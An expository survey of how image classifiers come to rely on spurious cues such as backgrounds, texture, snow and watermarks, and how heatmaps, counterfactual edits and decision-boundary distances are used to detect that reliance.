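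They found the same thing in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two hidden numbers. An 18-layer network relied too much on the larger object even when it was less predictive. In Waterbirds, they kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and raised the background's, which affected the network's accuracy much more than an ideal classifier's. This comparison is a little unfair to the network, because the ideal classifier is given the type of bird while the network has to work it out from pixels, and a classifier that is unsure about the bird should give more weight to the background.

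Treating a network's over-reliance on a cue as evidence that the cue is more available also risks circular reasoning. Hermann and colleagues avoid this by changing the background without changing how well it predicts the bird. Removing patches of the background, or removing its colour, raised accuracy on birds with misleading backgrounds. Enlarging the bird did too, although that also makes the bird easier to see.

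There is still no agreed measure of availability. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several definitions of a "simple" cue, including a cue that a probe can read before training, a cue that changes slowly across the input, and a cue with a short description. The choice of definition matters because a cue can meet one and fail another. A single pixel, for example, has a short description but changes abruptly across the input.

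### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a cue's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a class border that gets the best possible accuracy from that cue alone. For example, one brightness threshold separates white swans from all bears except polar bears. Shape might separate them more accurately, but it needs a more complicated border. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of ordinary training to find classifiers that use the simplest cue.

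In their simplest example, each input has two informative numbers. The first is 1 for class A and −1 for class B. The second is, say, 0 for class A and either 1 or −1 for class B. Either number alone identifies the class perfectly, but the first needs one threshold and the second needs two. Shah and colleagues add many numbers that are just noise and prove that gradient descent trains a network with one hidden layer to rely almost entirely on the first number. The weights on the second hardly move from their random starting values.

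The slope formula suggests why. At the start, the network gives each class a probability of about one half, so the slope for a weight depends on how the cue's average differs between the classes. The first number averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, while the second averages zero in both, so the pushes on the second number's weight roughly cancel. Once the network has learned to use the first number, little error remains to correct. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses the same mechanism to explain why its networks, trained on real images, learned a few broad patterns of light and dark although the fine detail was more predictive.

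In a test with images, Shah and colleagues placed digits above cars and trucks, a design that Kirichenko and colleagues later used too. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four convolutional architectures reached 100% accuracy. Randomly replacing the vehicles did not affect their predictions, while replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet one of the architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

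On new pictures of the same kind, ignoring the vehicle does no harm, because the digit alone is enough to identify the class. Simplicity bias does more harm when the simple cue is imperfect. In another dataset, one number predicted the class correctly 95% of the time with a single threshold, while dozens of others were always correct but needed six thresholds each. The networks scored about 95% on new data, and fell to chance when the researchers scrambled the simple number. When that number was missing from training, the networks learned the harder ones and scored 100%. A search over many training settings did not solve the problem.

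Other ways of training or selecting a network might produce one that responds to the vehicles. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the digits and vehicles again and reports finding such networks.

The number of training examples may also matter. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a rule plus a list of corrections. A simple rule that is right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 bits of correction per example. If a perfect rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe, it becomes the shorter option after roughly 3,500 examples. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks moved from simple to complex cues in the order the theory predicts. If the simple cue is also perfect, more examples of the same kind never make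 the complex one the shorter option. Adding pictures of zeros with cars would therefore not move the network to the complex cue, though adding a few zeros with trucks might.

### Cats with elephant skin

The best-known claim about cue choice in photographs is that networks trained on ImageNet favour texture over shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, using a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. People and networks had to assign each image to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and between 17% and 43% for three other networks.

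The researchers then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This kept the outlines and labels but made texture useless for predicting the class. The same architecture, trained on these pictures, chose the shape 81% of the time. Making one cue uninformative reversed the result, which is strong evidence that training data influences which cue a classifier uses.

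Their other results show that classifying ImageNet pictures does not require shape. A version of ResNet-50 that can combine information only within patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When it was trained and tested on repainted pictures instead, the figure was only 10.0%.

It is less certain how strongly the ordinary networks favour texture, because the measurement depends heavily on the test images. The repainting program spreads the elephant skin over the background as well as the cat. Wolff and Wolff covered the background with white and retested the same ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. Its share of shape answers rose from 21.4% to 66.3%, and to 87.7% when they also shrank the object to half its size.

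Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. People also often disagreed about what the textures were. Restricting the answers to a few categories made convolutional networks look less dependent on texture. They recognised an average of 20% of shapes and 30% of textures under the restriction, but 4% and 21% when they could give any ImageNet label.

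### Removing one kind of cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues tested both people and networks on 800 ImageNet pictures in 16 categories, suppressing shape, texture or colour in turn. Shuffling a 3 × 3 grid of pieces disrupted global shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

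| | Without global shape | Without local shape | With texture reduced | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

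The standard network lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, but nearly three quarters when shuffling destroyed local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Some classes differ from the average. An ImageNet network recognised school buses largely by their yellow colour, and in a test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 12% depended on texture at least as much as on local shape.

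Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges to the picture. To measure their effect, the researchers laid the edges of an 8 × 8 grid over unshuffled pictures. The standard ResNet-50 kept 54.0% of its accuracy with the edges alone and 6.9% after full shuffling. The edges alone therefore do a lot of damage, and the 27.6% in the table probably overstates how much the network relies on local shape. The false edges do not explain the benefit of modern training, however, because the modern network kept almost the same share of its accuracy as the standard one with the edges alone (55.4%) but much more after full shuffling (34.4%).

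Jiang and colleagues, who compared distortions that did similar damage, measure that damage as

$$1 - \frac{J_{\text{distorted}}}{J_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $J$ is the spread between the classes divided by the spread within them, calculated from fixed, hand-designed measurements of the picture. They also replaced shuffling with a smooth warping of the image, and used blur to remove texture. All five of the convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from equally damaging warping, which they take as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

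Warping is an improvement because it avoids the false edges. But blur softens outlines as well as texture, and matching the amount of damage does not ensure that each distortion damages only the intended cue. The dispute is also partly about terminology, since a patch of fur contains many small edges that one researcher might call texture and another local shape. Burgert and colleagues suggest that Geirhos's networks may have been following local shape. Both sides could agree that standard networks depend heavily on small-scale detail and much less on the overall arrangement of the object.

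### The same photographs, a different recipe

The two ResNet-50 networks in the table share an architecture and the same ImageNet photographs and labels, yet the second relies much less on local shape. As with the training settings in Waterbirds, the data alone does not determine which cues a network uses. But the modern recipe changes several things at once. It trains for 600 passes instead of 100, uses a different loss and optimiser, and alters the pictures during training, for instance by erasing rectangles and pasting in parts of other pictures. A defender of the strong claim about data could reply that these alterations mean the two networks were trained on different data.

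*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) separates some of these factors. The researchers first showed that convolutional networks can learn to classify by shape about as easily as by texture when the labels depend on shape. They then trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different alterations and scored it on Geirhos's conflicting images. The changes in the table are cumulative.

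| Training on ImageNet | Share of shape answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colours distorted | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur added | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise added | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Standard training crops can be as small as 8% of the picture, which often cuts off the object's outline and leaves its texture. Larger crops make shape a more reliable cue, while blur, noise and colour changes make surface detail a less reliable one. This fits the idea that the pictures a network actually receives determine what it relies on. The share of all test images that the network classified by shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, so its increased reliance on shape isn't only an effect of the ratio that Kim and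 colleagues criticise.

The last row uses the same alterations as the row before and only extends training, yet the share of shape answers rises by another seven points. The share also depends on architecture, ranging from 11.2% to 28.2% across four architectures with the same standard cropping. In the extreme case, the network limited to 9 × 9 patches cannot use the overall shape of an object, whatever the pictures contain. The strong form of the claim is therefore false, even if altered pictures count as different data.

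The weak form fits these results well, and the training data still matters a great deal. When Geirhos and colleagues removed the link between texture and label, the share of shape answers rose by 59 percentage points, a much larger change than longer training or a different architecture produced in these experiments.

### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also asked whether networks rely on different cues for different kinds of image. They trained ResNet-50 on five collections each of ordinary photographs, medical images and satellite images, and applied the same distortions. The photograph networks lost the most accuracy when shuffling disrupted local shape, and little when texture or colour was removed. Most of the medical networks depended heavily on colour, but the one for chest X-rays, which are already grey, did not. The satellite networks were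 the most sensitive to texture and also lost accuracy without colour.

These differences are plausible, because stained tissue and skin lesions vary in colour, while farmland and residential areas are repeating patterns with no distinct outline. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. In the main results, the photograph networks were pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks started from random weights. The number of training passes, the learning rate and sometimes the image size also differed.

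The researchers partly checked the effect of the starting weights. Photograph networks that started from random weights were more sensitive to the loss of texture and colour than pretrained ones. In satellite networks, pretraining likewise reduced the damage from losing texture or colour by up to 20%, and it increased the damage from losing shape by up to 7%. The pattern for medical and satellite images stayed broadly the same, so the starting weights probably explain only part of the difference between the domains.

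Jiang and colleagues' objection about unequal damage applies even more strongly here. The same smoothing filter may remove nearly everything that distinguishes two kinds of field but almost nothing that distinguishes a cat from a car. A larger drop in accuracy on satellite images would then show that their classes differ mainly in texture, but not necessarily that the network relies on texture more than it should. Some of the medical networks were also inaccurate to start with. The one for retinal images averaged only 44.5% across its classes, so it had little accuracy to lose.

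A more direct test would be to repaint the satellite pictures, as Geirhos and colleagues did with ImageNet, and train a network on the repainted versions from random weights, with the training procedure otherwise unchanged. If the network came to rely on the layout of roads and buildings, the change would be due to the data. If it failed to learn the classes at all, the original pictures probably contained few useful cues besides texture and colour.

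## Huskies, wolves and images near the border between two classes

Researchers can disagree about whether a patch of fur is texture or local shape, but anyone can recognise snow. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They deliberately used training photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow, to find out whether people would notice the problem.

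### A classifier trained badly on purpose

The classifier was trained on 20 photographs, picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It was a logistic regression, which computed the log-odds of "wolf" as a weighted sum of activations from an early layer of Inception, a pretrained Google network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

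The experiment's design left the classifier little to use besides snow. Snow predicted the label perfectly, and the classifier's features came from an early layer, which mostly responds to edges and colours, so the two animals would have been hard to tell apart even without the snow. An ordinary network trained on thousands of wolf images might rely on snow much less.

Ribeiro and his colleagues explained the classifier's predictions with LIME, their own perturbation method, which hides random patches of a picture and fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs. For a husky that the classifier had misclassified as a wolf, the patches with the most weight showed snow.

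Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning looked at ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier was right about eight and wrong about two, a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

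| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second row is good evidence that a heatmap can make a large, visible cue easy to spot. The fall in trust is harder to interpret, because no students looked at the predictions a second time without explanations, and none saw explanations of a good classifier. Some students may have become more doubtful just by thinking about the question for longer.

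Twelve students suspected that the classifier was relying on the snow before they saw any explanation. They could only have used its two mistakes to tell whether it was relying on the snow or the animal, because both indicated the same class in the eight images it classified correctly.

### How much snow is worth

Most classifiers use several cues at once, so whether snow changes the answer depends on the other cues in the picture. Suppose snow appears in 90% of wolf pictures and 10% of husky pictures, and the cues are independent given the class. Snow then adds log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, to the log-odds of "wolf".

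Suppose two huskies are photographed in snow. One is clearly a husky, and everything in the image except the snow gives log-odds of −4 for "wolf". The other is partly hidden or has unusual markings, and everything except the snow gives log-odds of only −1. The table gives the probability of "wolf" for each image under three training sets.

| Training set | Clear husky (−4) | Unclear husky (−1) |
|---|---|---|
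| Snow equally common in both classes | 2% | 27% |
| Snow in 90% of wolves and 10% of huskies | 14% | 77% |
| The same, with nine wolves for every husky | 60% | 97% |

With the second training set, the classifier still gets the clear husky right but labels the unclear one a wolf, which it would not have done if snow had been balanced. The third training set adds another 2.2 because the odds of "wolf" start at 9 to 1 before the classifier uses any cue. This is enough to make it misclassify even the clear husky.

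The absence of snow also lowers the log-odds by 2.2, so replacing snow with grass lowers them by 4.4 in total. With equal classes, this changes the label only if the rest of the picture contributes between −2.2 and 2.2. With nine wolves per husky, the range is from −4.4 to 0. Changing the class balance moves the class border, so different pictures end up near it, but the effect of snow on the log-odds stays the same.

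A cue can therefore be easier to detect in images near the border. For the classifier trained on the second set, replacing the snow with grass lowers the probability of "wolf" from 77% to 4% for the unclear husky, but only from 14% to 0.2% for the clear one. For an even clearer husky, at −8, the probability falls by less than one percentage point. Someone who tested the classifier only on very clear pictures might conclude that it ignored snow.

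But in clear cases, the cue is hard to detect only if a tester looks at labels or probabilities. The log-odds change by 4.4 for every picture. Swapping the token in a chest X-ray also changed the log-odds a lot without changing the label. A tester who can read the logits therefore doesn't need images near the border to find this kind of cue.

The example assumes that the classifier adds up its evidence, and a real network may not. It might use snow only when the animal's face isn't visible. Replacing the snow would then change the logits of an unclear picture much more than those of a clear one, so border images would reveal a reliance on snow that clear images could not. A tester has to make the same edit to both kinds of picture and compare the changes in their logits to tell these cases apart.

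### Slopes and distances

Gradient heatmaps are also affected by how close a picture is to the border. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, give the short proof that with two classes, the softmax probability depends only on the difference between the logits. If $z$ is the logit of "wolf" minus the logit of "husky", the probability of "wolf" is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Differentiating with respect to the pixels gives

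$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla z.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at the border, where $p = 0.5$. It is 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. So if the slope of $z$ is the same in two pictures, one at the border and one that the classifier is 99% sure of, the slope of the probability is about 25 times as large in the first.

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed this gradient of the probability as an explanation and noted that it grows larger at the border between two classes. Ribeiro and colleagues object that the gradient is hard to interpret for confident predictions because it is close to zero.

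The factor makes no difference within a single heatmap, because it multiplies every pixel by the same number and software usually rescales each map before displaying it. It does matter when averaging the maps of many pictures, because one picture near the border can then count as much as 25 classified with high confidence. Using the slope of $z$ instead of $p$ avoids this.

The slope of $z$ also gives an estimate of how far a picture is from the border. Moving a small distance in the steepest direction changes $z$ by that distance times the length of the gradient, and $z$ has to reach zero, so

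$$\text{distance} \approx \frac{|z|}{\lVert\nabla z\rVert}.$$

For the unclear husky in snow, $z$ is 1.2. If the gradient has a length of 0.4, the border is about 3 units away.

This is exact if the slope stays the same all the way to the border, as in a linear classifier. A network of ReLU units divides the space of possible images into many regions and is linear within each one, so the slope usually changes on the way. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) explain in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that the nearest border may be in a different region from the image. The gradient then points towards where some other piece of border would be if it were extended, and there may be no real border there.

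They also prove that if the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance near the picture, then the gradient at the picture differs from the gradient at the nearest border point by at most $\lambda$ times the distance from the picture to that point. A gradient heatmap is therefore a more reliable guide to the border when the picture is close to it. This is a better reason to study border images than the factor of 25, which changes the size of the gradient but not which pixels stand out.

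### Heatmaps measured from the border

Wang and colleagues used this idea to make heatmaps for pictures that are not near a border. They searched for the nearest point where the label changes, using several methods for finding adversarial examples. These are pictures altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. One kind of heatmap shows the gradient at that point. Another adds up the gradients along the straight line from that point to the picture.

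Standard integrated gradients starts from a blank image instead. The colour of the blank image can affect the result, because a pixel that has the same colour in the blank image and the image being explained always gets a score of zero. For example, a black starting image hides the importance of a black dog. Starting from the border removes this arbitrary choice.

Wang and colleagues tested their heatmaps on 1,500 ImageNet pictures by measuring the share of total importance that fell inside the rectangle around the object. For an ordinary 50-layer network, the share was 54% when they added up gradients from the class border, 50% for standard integrated gradients, and 47% for the plain gradient, taken at either the picture or the class border. For a network trained to resist adversarial changes, adding up gradients from the class border gave 74%, while the other methods gave 60% to 65%.

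These figures don't show that the border heatmaps are more faithful to the network. A heatmap scores well when it marks the object, but the network may rely on something else. A perfectly faithful heatmap of the husky and wolf classifier would mark the snow and get a very low score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rectangles are imperfect, but mostly because some are too large or leave out relevant objects. Hiding the marked pixels and measuring the change in the logits would be a more direct test.

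### Why a husky and not a wolf?

With more than two classes, a picture's class can border several others, and different cues can matter at each border. Baehrens and colleagues give a simple example, a classifier that uses flower measurements to separate *Iris versicolor* from two other iris species. The explanation for *Iris setosa* was that its petals were smaller than those of *versicolor*, and for *Iris virginica* that they were larger. A summary of the whole dataset could show only that petal size matters.

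Whether snow counts as evidence depends on which classes are being compared, as with the soldier's uniform in the pickelhaube pictures. Suppose snow is common in pictures of wolves but equally rare in pictures of huskies and beagles. An accurate heatmap should then mark the snow when comparing "husky" with "wolf", but not when comparing "husky" with "beagle". An ordinary heatmap for the "husky" logit doesn't make either comparison.

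To compare class A with class B, a heatmap can use the slope of the difference between their logits, $\nabla y_A - \nabla y_B$. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, so the fur and ears that huskies share with wolves disappear from the map. The slope of a softmax probability makes a similar comparison with all the other classes at once:

$$\nabla p_A = p_A(1-p_A)\Big[\nabla y_A - \sum_{s\neq A}\frac{p_s}{1-p_A}\,\nabla y_s\Big].$$

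Each of the other classes counts in proportion to its probability, so the classes that came closest to winning have the most influence.

A heatmap for one class can combine two quite different questions. Ribeiro and colleagues show a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar. Inception gave this image probabilities of 32% for "electric guitar", 24% for "acoustic guitar" and 21% for "Labrador". By the formula, the heatmap for "electric guitar" weights the comparison with "acoustic guitar" by 0.35 and the comparison with "Labrador" by 0.31. Nearly the whole guitar helps to separate "electric guitar" from "Labrador", but only a few details can separate it from "acoustic guitar". Someone who wants to know why the network chose the wrong kind of guitar should compare only the two guitar classes.

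Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) tested the probability version in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, which repeats an earlier study. They used a network that recognises 200 bird species and chose pictures for which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. Ordinary heatmaps for the top two species differed mainly in intensity. The contrastive heatmaps were almost complementary, so areas in favour of one species counted against the other.

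That pattern arises partly because, in any network, whatever raises one species' probability must lower the other's when the two share nearly all of it. A better test was to blur everything except the areas that a heatmap marked in favour of the second species. On average, this raised that species' share of the top two's combined probability from 29% to 46% with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 76% with the contrastive version. The contrastive heatmaps were therefore better at finding the areas that determine which of the two species the network favours.

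In one picture, the contrastive heatmap for the top species strongly highlighted a few spots in the background. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the network may have been using the background, a possibility that someone looking for spurious cues would want to check.

They also found that subtracting the average of all the other classes, without weighting them by probability, gave almost the same heatmap as making no comparison, so the choice of contrast class matters more than whether there is one. Most of the 200 species are birds that nobody would confuse with the one in the picture.

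### Swapping pieces of two birds

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) make the comparison with a second photograph in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*. To explain why a network labelled a bird a crested auklet and not a red-faced cormorant, they use a photograph that the network labels a red-faced cormorant. The network's last convolutional layer represents each photograph as a 7 × 7 grid of cells. Their program tests all 2,401 ways of replacing one cell of the auklet grid with one from the cormorant grid, and keeps the swap that most increases the probability of "cormorant". It repeats this until the label changes. For this pair, the best swap replaced the beak.

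Changing the label took 7.4 swaps on average when the contrast class was chosen at random, and 5.3 when it was a species with similar features. This fits the idea that a bird is closer to its border with a similar species.

They also checked how much the choice of contrast class affects the explanation. The program chose the same cell of the original bird 78% of the time with different photographs of the same contrast species, but only 42% of the time with different contrast species. The 78% figure already reflects the variation caused by changing the second photograph, so most of the further drop to 42% must come from the change of species.

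Some swaps make no sense to a person, as when the program replaced one bird's head with another bird's long legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) prevents this by requiring both regions to show the same part of the bird. That makes the explanations easier to read, but it could hide a real fault. If the network treats legs in an odd place as evidence, a method that only swaps legs for legs may not show it.

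Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, avoid the search, which makes their method at least 50 times faster. They multiply three heatmaps together. The first is high where the picture supports class A, the second where it does not support class B, and the third where the picture is easy for the network to classify. The product should show the evidence for A that is not also evidence for B. In a picture of a Laysan albatross, with the sooty albatross as the contrast class, the method marked the throat and bill, which are white and yellow in the Laysan albatross and black in the sooty albatross. The method's advantage over ordinary heatmaps was larger when the two species were similar, because their ordinary heatmaps overlapped more.

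Wang and Vasconcelos also used the heatmaps to teach two species of warbler to people who couldn't tell them apart. Learners who saw ten pairs of pictures with the marked regions highlighted averaged 95% on a test, compared with 77% for those who saw the whole pictures and 60% for those who saw random regions. The marked regions therefore contain differences between the species. This doesn't show that the network relies on those differences, since the learners could have used any difference that was visible there. Goyal and colleagues had run a similar study with 26 students, and found a smaller advantage over Grad-CAM (78.8% against 74.3%) that could easily be due to chance.

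### How training data places the border

If the training data determines which cues are useful, it should also affect where the borders are. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* by measuring how far an input has to move in different directions before the predicted label changes.

The first experiment used artificial data in which each example consisted of 100 numbers. Only one combination of these numbers, the informative direction, differed between the two classes, and the rest was noise. After training, the median distance to the border was 2.5 in the informative direction, 12.4 when the search could use any of the other 99 directions, and 102 when it could use only three of them. The network had placed a border across the informative direction, and changes in the other directions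 had little effect on its output.

Nobody knows all the informative directions in photographs, so the researchers divided each picture into broad patterns of light and dark (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies). For networks trained on ImageNet or on handwritten digits, the border was close to the images in the low frequencies and far away in the high ones. To check whether this came from the data or the networks, they swapped the low and high frequencies in every picture and trained new networks. The distances largely swapped too, so most of the pattern must have come from the data.

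For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the border was about equally close at all frequencies. The researchers then trained another network on the same pictures with the fine detail removed. Its border was far away in the high frequencies, which means that it did not respond to fine detail. It was only about 3% less accurate on ordinary pictures, so a network could do almost as well without this detail. The original network nevertheless relied on it heavily, and scored just 27% on pictures that lacked it.

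A few more rounds of training on the filtered pictures removed the original network's dependence on fine detail. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that a border lasts only while the training data contains the features that maintain it.

The researchers also say that networks create borders only where they find features that separate the training classes, but a network may not create one for every such feature. They note that the high frequencies of the handwritten digits may contain useful information that the network ignores. A distant border in some direction therefore shows that the network doesn't use a cue, though the data may still contain it. This fits the weak form of the claim about training data.

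Small changes to the training data can move a border a long way. In another artificial dataset, a single threshold on one number separated the classes, with a small gap between them. A second number had a much larger range, but the classes alternated along it in bands. When the gap in the first number was very small, the network used the bands and almost ignored the first number. Once the gap passed a certain size, the network switched abruptly to using only the first number. Accuracy on new data was 100% either way, so the switch would not have shown up in a test score.

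The researchers then altered 100 of the 50,000 training pictures of a CIFAR-10 network, each just enough to change the network's prediction. They trained the network a little further on these pictures with their original labels. Around those 100 pictures, the border moved much further away in the direction of the change. Around 1,000 unaltered pictures it moved much less, and overall accuracy stayed at 90%. By analogy, adding a few huskies in snow might correct the border near similar huskies without removing the network's reliance on snow elsewhere. Nobody has tested this on the husky and wolf classifier.

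### A bird between two wires

In *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, Yousefzadeh (2022) looked for ambiguous pictures in CIFAR-10 by measuring distances between features instead of pixels. The network's last hidden layer describes each picture with 64 numbers, and the logits are weighted sums of those numbers. The borders between classes are therefore flat in this space, and a program can find the exact distance to the nearest one.

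He also measured the distance from each test picture's features to the nearest weighted average of the training pictures' features. For 78.3% of the test pictures, this distance was smaller than the distance to the border. He treats the other 21.7% as ambiguous, because they are relatively close to a border and relatively far from the training set.

One of these pictures, of a bird between two parallel wires, was 0.37 from the nearest border and 2.14 from the training pictures. When Yousefzadeh edited out the wires, the distance to the border rose to 1.23 and the distance to the training pictures fell to 0.61.

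The wires evidently helped to put the picture near the border. But they were probably not a spurious cue in the usual sense, because Yousefzadeh reports that no training picture had similar wires around a bird. The network may have had no consistent way to interpret them. In the husky example, an image is near the border because familiar cues favor different classes, whereas the bird seems to be near the border because something in the picture is unfamiliar. The distance to the border is small in both cases, so we can't use it to distinguish them. The distance to the training pictures may help, but the edit would have to be repeated on many pictures to show how reliably.

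### When the nearest border misleads

An image can also be close to the border in pixels and far from it in features. The first test picture in CIFAR-10 is a cat, and its nearest border in the feature space is with "bird", 2.5 units away. In that space, 437 training pictures are closer to the cat than the border is. In pixels, however, the border is usually so close to a picture that a person can't see the change needed to cross it.

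This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn how a classifier uses snow from the nearest border point. The smallest change that turns "husky" into "wolf" is likely to be a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, and it may have nothing to do with snow. The results of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that such a pattern exploits a different cue, which does separate the classes in the training data even if people can't see it.

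Yousefzadeh suggests that extreme closeness to a border in the feature space can reveal adversarial pictures. In his tests, a simple distance threshold detected all of them. One adversarial picture was 0.0001 from the border, while the original was 2.5 away. This closeness may reflect the attacks used more than adversarial pictures in general, since some attacks stop as soon as the label changes. Pictures pushed well past the border would be harder to detect, and Yousefzadeh proposes studying them.

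Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, try to find border points that resemble real pictures. They argue that pixel distances are misleading because moving an object slightly changes many pixels without changing what a person sees. They first train a network to compress pictures into short lists of numbers and rebuild them. They then draw lines from one picture's list to the lists of nearby training pictures of the other class, and repeatedly halve each line to find where the label changes. Finally, they create many examples around the nearest border point and fit a simple model that predicts the classifier's answers from properties that people have chosen and labelled.

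The same researchers point out that LIME has a weakness when an image is near several borders. If one border depends on snow and another on the shape of the ears, LIME can return an average of the two that describes neither. Their method describes only the nearest border, which is clearer but leaves out the other.

They also think an explanation should depend only on the border, not on the classifier's probabilities, which are often poorly calibrated. That is reasonable for someone who has been refused a loan and wants to know what would have changed the decision, but it is less suitable for finding spurious cues. In the worked example, snow raised the clear husky's probability of "wolf" from 2% to 14% without changing its label, and an explanation based only on the border could fail to show this effect.

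### Testing whether the snow matters

A more direct approach is to change only the cue in question. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) describes a method that makes realistic changes only inside a chosen region, such as a bird's head or body, until the label changes. With a picture of a husky in snow, the method could change only the background or only the animal. If a modest change to the background changed the label, this would be good evidence that the background mattered for that picture.

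An experimenter would still need to check what the generator had drawn. It might turn the snow into grass, but it might also add a faint pattern that happens to affect the network. The experimenter could avoid this by choosing a new background in advance, without the classifier, and using it for many animals. Pasting a different patch of snow behind the husky would show how much of the effect came from the editing itself.

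Researchers should make the same edits to clear pictures as to border ones. Border pictures are useful for finding a cue, but they exaggerate how often it changes the label. In the worked example, replacing the snow changes the label only when the rest of the picture contributes between −2.2 and 2.2. If 5% of the photographs are in that range, replacing the snow changes the label for only that 5%, though it may do so for nearly every picture in a set chosen for being ambiguous.

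None of these edits shows that the training data caused the reliance on snow. Testing that would require training a second classifier on the same number of wolves and huskies, with snow equally common behind both, and giving it the same border pictures. In the worked example, this change would lower the unclear husky's probability of "wolf" from 77% to 27%. Ribeiro and colleagues did not train such a classifier because they wanted to know whether people would notice the snow. With only 20 photographs and features from an early layer, a balanced version of their classifier might not have learned to tell the animals apart.

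## The horse photographs with a watermark, and what heatmaps show

Ribeiro and his colleagues knew about the snow because they had picked the photographs themselves, but nobody had planned the cue in the horse photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 pictures in 20 classes that researchers used for years to compare classifiers. The cue is a copyright tag at the bottom or in the bottom left corner of roughly a fifth of the horse pictures. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, noticed the tag only because one classifier's heatmaps marked that corner. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines the case in more detail.

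### A tag in the corner

The researchers were comparing a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet with a Fisher vector classifier, which is an older design. The Fisher vector classifier converts the picture to grey, describes the edges in many small patches, and compares each patch with 256 typical patterns. It averages the results over the whole picture and over seven sections of it, then uses a weighted sum of these averages to score each class.

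The Fisher vector classifier and the network did about equally well on horses. Their average precision, which measures how consistently a classifier ranks horse pictures above the others, was 80.5% and 81.6% respectively. Over all 20 classes, the network scored 12 points higher.

Heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation marked the horse and rider for the network, but the corner with the tag for the Fisher vector classifier. The average of its heatmaps over many horse pictures also marked that corner.

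The researchers then removed the tag from a picture of a horse. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer and heatmap stayed the same. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These edits are better evidence of what each classifier relies on than the heatmaps are, but the researchers describe only individual examples and don't report how often the edits changed the answer across the test set.

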